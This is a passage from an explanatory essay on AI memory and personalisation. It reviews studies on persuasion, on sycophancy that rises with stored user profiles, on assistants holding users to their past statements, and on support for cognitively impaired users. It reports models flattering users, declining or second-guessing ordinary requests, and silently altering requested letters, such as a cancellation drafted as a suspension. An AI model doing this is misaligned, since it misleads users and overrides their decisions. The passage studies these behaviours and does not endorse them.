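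People also stated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they were to invest in each company, but personalised context made almost no difference to these answers. They moved towards the AI's order by 27.6 points with it and 27.4 without it. Personalisation may have affected the rankings more because a slight change of preference can swap two companies that someone rates about equally. The experiment gives better evidence that personalisation changes how people rank companies than that it changes how they would invest.

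For the charity worker, the important choice is the order. If the assistant writes "you have always put young people first, so open with the youth project", it is using personalised context in much the same way as the investors' AI did. But that AI was instructed to argue for one side. An assistant without such instructions might use the same details to help the worker compare the options.

### Memory and flattery

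An assistant can also use what it has stored to agree with its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the stories from posts on the discussion site Reddit, where users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

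Each model answered without any background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
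| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes come from a regression that also controlled for the students' gender and politics, so adding the changes to the first column gives only a rough estimate of the new rates.

Surprisingly, the short profile had a larger effect than the history it came from, probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the history didn't. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information. If so, a developer could reduce sycophancy by rewriting the instruction, without changing the memory. Some of the effect of chat history isn't due to personalisation. When the researchers gave the models long conversations that contained nothing about the student, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout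 and nine for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All five models date from 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.1, showed no significant change, so memory may not make every assistant flatter its user more. The charity worker could check their own assistant by describing the same quarrel with a trustee once with memory on and once with it off, and comparing the answers.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found a more uniform effect across several models and four memory systems. One of their tests used questions that contained a factual mistake related to the user's interests. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting the mistake without memory, and 44 or less with it. Filtering or compressing the memories recovered some of the loss, but often made the models worse at using relevant memories. At least with these methods, developers therefore face a trade-off between having an assistant remember its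 user's circumstances and having it correct the user's mistakes.

### Advisers and debating partners

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) compared the answers nine models gave with and without an invented description of the user. A tenth model judged each pair of answers. If personalisation made no difference, the personalised answer would win half the time.

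On requests for personal advice, the personalised answer accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 27% of pairs. The models used the personal details to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, the personalised answer accepted the user's opinion more readily in 70% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. In their account, personal details make a model more likely to challenge a user it is advising, and more likely to give way to one it is talking to as an equal.

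The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't put the same question to a model in both roles, so the difference may come from the questions. They also classed one test as a conversation between equals, although it looks a lot like advice. The model in that test had to defend a user's long-term goal against something the user wanted now. Giving the model a description of the user made no significant difference to how often it gave in over ten rounds. It gave in more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience.

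Kelley and Riedl also used Reddit stories in which the writer was at fault, and found that personalisation didn't change how the models assigned blame. This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who gave their models a real student's profile and told them to personalise. Kelley and Riedl gave theirs a random description and no instruction about what to do with it. This difference is another reason to suspect that the instruction produced Jain and colleagues' result, though the models and the scoring differed too.

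### When the assistant holds people to their past

A sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what its user wants at that moment. The study *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, October 2026) describes the opposite fault, in which an assistant gives so much weight to earlier conversations that it resists or alters the user's current request.

In Yang's main test, a model and a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course, for instance by asking for an email offering Alex the job back after insisting that the removal was right. Six models wrote 197 of the 270 messages requested after these discussions, whereas the five models tested without them wrote all 130. GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 of its messages, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only four of 45, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider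 first. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained unrequested changes, such as an apology.

Asking for an explanation may be reasonable, since the executive gave no reason for the reversal and a good human assistant might have asked too. Changing the message is worse, because the user may not notice. Yang tested this on 360 Americans, who played investors pulling out of a startup and asked an assistant with scripted replies for a letter cancelling their investment. For 60 of them, the assistant produced a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 sent it. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, the 60 felt no more questioned by the assistant than people whose assistant had obeyed.

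When the assistant objected openly, by challenging the decision or asking whether the person wanted to hear its opinion, every letter people sent was the one they had requested. The drawback was that only 47% to 61% of people sent one, compared with 88% of those whose assistant obeyed.

Yang's histories were single long conversations, so the results may not apply to memories that an assistant stores for months. But it is easy to imagine the trustees closing the youth project while the assistant's profile describes the charity worker as the project's champion. The assistant might then draft a letter that calls the project "paused", which would sound like something the worker might write. The worker should check that any letter announcing a decision states it correctly, even if the rest sounds familiar.

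### Personalisation that serves independence

The same kind of personal information can help someone think for themselves. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes a system by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Maja Malaya that uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from feedback which actions best serve a chosen goal. For each decision, the system can show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It chooses based on how skilled the person seems to be, how much they enjoy thinking things through, and how confident the AI is.

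The researchers tested the system in two experiments, in which 316 and 964 people chose suitable exercise for fictional patients. When the goal was accuracy, people who used the system made better decisions than people who always got a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

The researchers also tested a version whose goal was learning, but Harvard SEAS reports results only for accuracy. Learning is probably harder to optimise for, because a system can check at once whether a decision was right, but needs a later test without help to check whether someone has learned. The system might detect that the charity worker's new colleague chooses good examples but struggles with opening sentences, and withhold help only with the openings.

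### People who need lasting support

Some people will never be able to do a task alone, or could do so only with great effort, so independence from the tool is the wrong default for them. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used AI systems for things like health questions, memory exercises and company. Many of these systems had protective features, such as limits on what the AI could answer or a requirement to involve a carer. These features supported people with severe impairment, but could restrict the autonomy of people with mild impairment, who could still decide more for themselves.

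Meng and colleagues warn that the conflict between safety and autonomy persists as an illness progresses but becomes harder to see, because people lose the ability to notice a restriction or object to it. The study has the same difficulty, since the researchers interviewed 31 of the 45 people directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14, who included everyone with severe impairment. The evidence that protection suits people with severe impairment therefore comes from those who look after them.

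An AI-off test makes little sense for someone with advancing dementia who uses an assistant to keep track of their medicines. Their family would learn nothing new from a low score, and the test might distress the person. A more useful test would check what the person can do with the support in place, and whether they still make the decisions they can. The assistant could let them choose their lunch long after it has taken over the timing of their tablets, and hand over or take back tasks as their condition changes.

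Some of the other safeguards matter more for people with a lasting need for help. A person who can't fall back on their own memory needs a printed list of medicines and a relative who will notice an outage. They also need to be able to take their profile to another provider if one company closes, so that they don't depend on a single vendor even though they can't do without an assistant.

### Choosing task by task

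People can choose between usefulness and independence separately for each task. The charity worker could vary how much personal information the assistant gets, and what it does, from one task to the next.

| Task | What personalisation adds | What it could cost | A reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding contacts and past promises | Saves hours of searching | The information is out of reach in an outage | Full memory, with copies in the charity's own files |
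| Writing a routine update | A draft in the right tone | A little practice | Full memory and a complete draft |
| Writing the first page for a new funder | Comments on this writer's usual mistakes | The practice that matters most | The worker writes first, then the assistant comments |
| Deciding which project to cut | Arguments that fit the worker's values | The worker's own judgement | No memory, and the case for each project |
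| Talking over a bad week | Less to explain | Growing attachment | Memory if the worker wants it, without claims of feeling or friendship |

The defaults add the most work where personal background is most useful. Without memory, the worker might spend 20 minutes explaining the charity's situation before discussing which project to cut. Doing this three times a year would take an hour, which seems worthwhile for advice that doesn't start from the worker's old preferences. Going without memory for every routine update would take far longer and protect very little.

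Another user might fill in the table differently, so a natural test is what the user wants on reflection. The assistant could ask the charity worker, on a day without a deadline, which tasks they want to be able to do alone, and then keep to the answer. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn how the parts fitted together. When the programmer later asked for a complete component, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant was enforcing its user's rule, whereas the executive had given Claude Sonnet 4.6 no such rule.

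One weakness of the test is that people change their minds, and it isn't always clear which wish is the considered one. In Yang's experiment, 43% of the investors whose assistant simply obeyed switched from cancelling their investment to suspending it, although they had signed a statement explaining why they were withdrawing. A stored wish should therefore carry a date and be easy for the user to overrule. The programmer's rule was useful partly because the programmer could still have overruled it.

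Dependence can also produce the wishes used to judge it. In preference inversion, for example, people no longer want back an ability they have lost. People also can't endorse a loss they don't know about, and the Turkish students who had used open chat didn't realise they had learned less. The charity worker should see the result of an unaided attempt before deciding whether the skill is worth keeping.

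If the assistant infers how much help people want instead of asking them, a vendor that earns more when they use its product more has a reason to conclude that they want more help. Ratings would tend to support that conclusion, since Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions of a relationship-seeking chatbot overstated how engaging they would find it a few weeks later.

Finally, other people sometimes have a stake in the user's skill too. Passengers have an interest in whether a pilot can land without the autopilot, whatever the pilot prefers. The charity worker might decide, after careful thought and an honest test, that they never want to write another report alone. The charity would still need somebody who could, so it would have to pay for the worker to practise anyway or train the new colleague.
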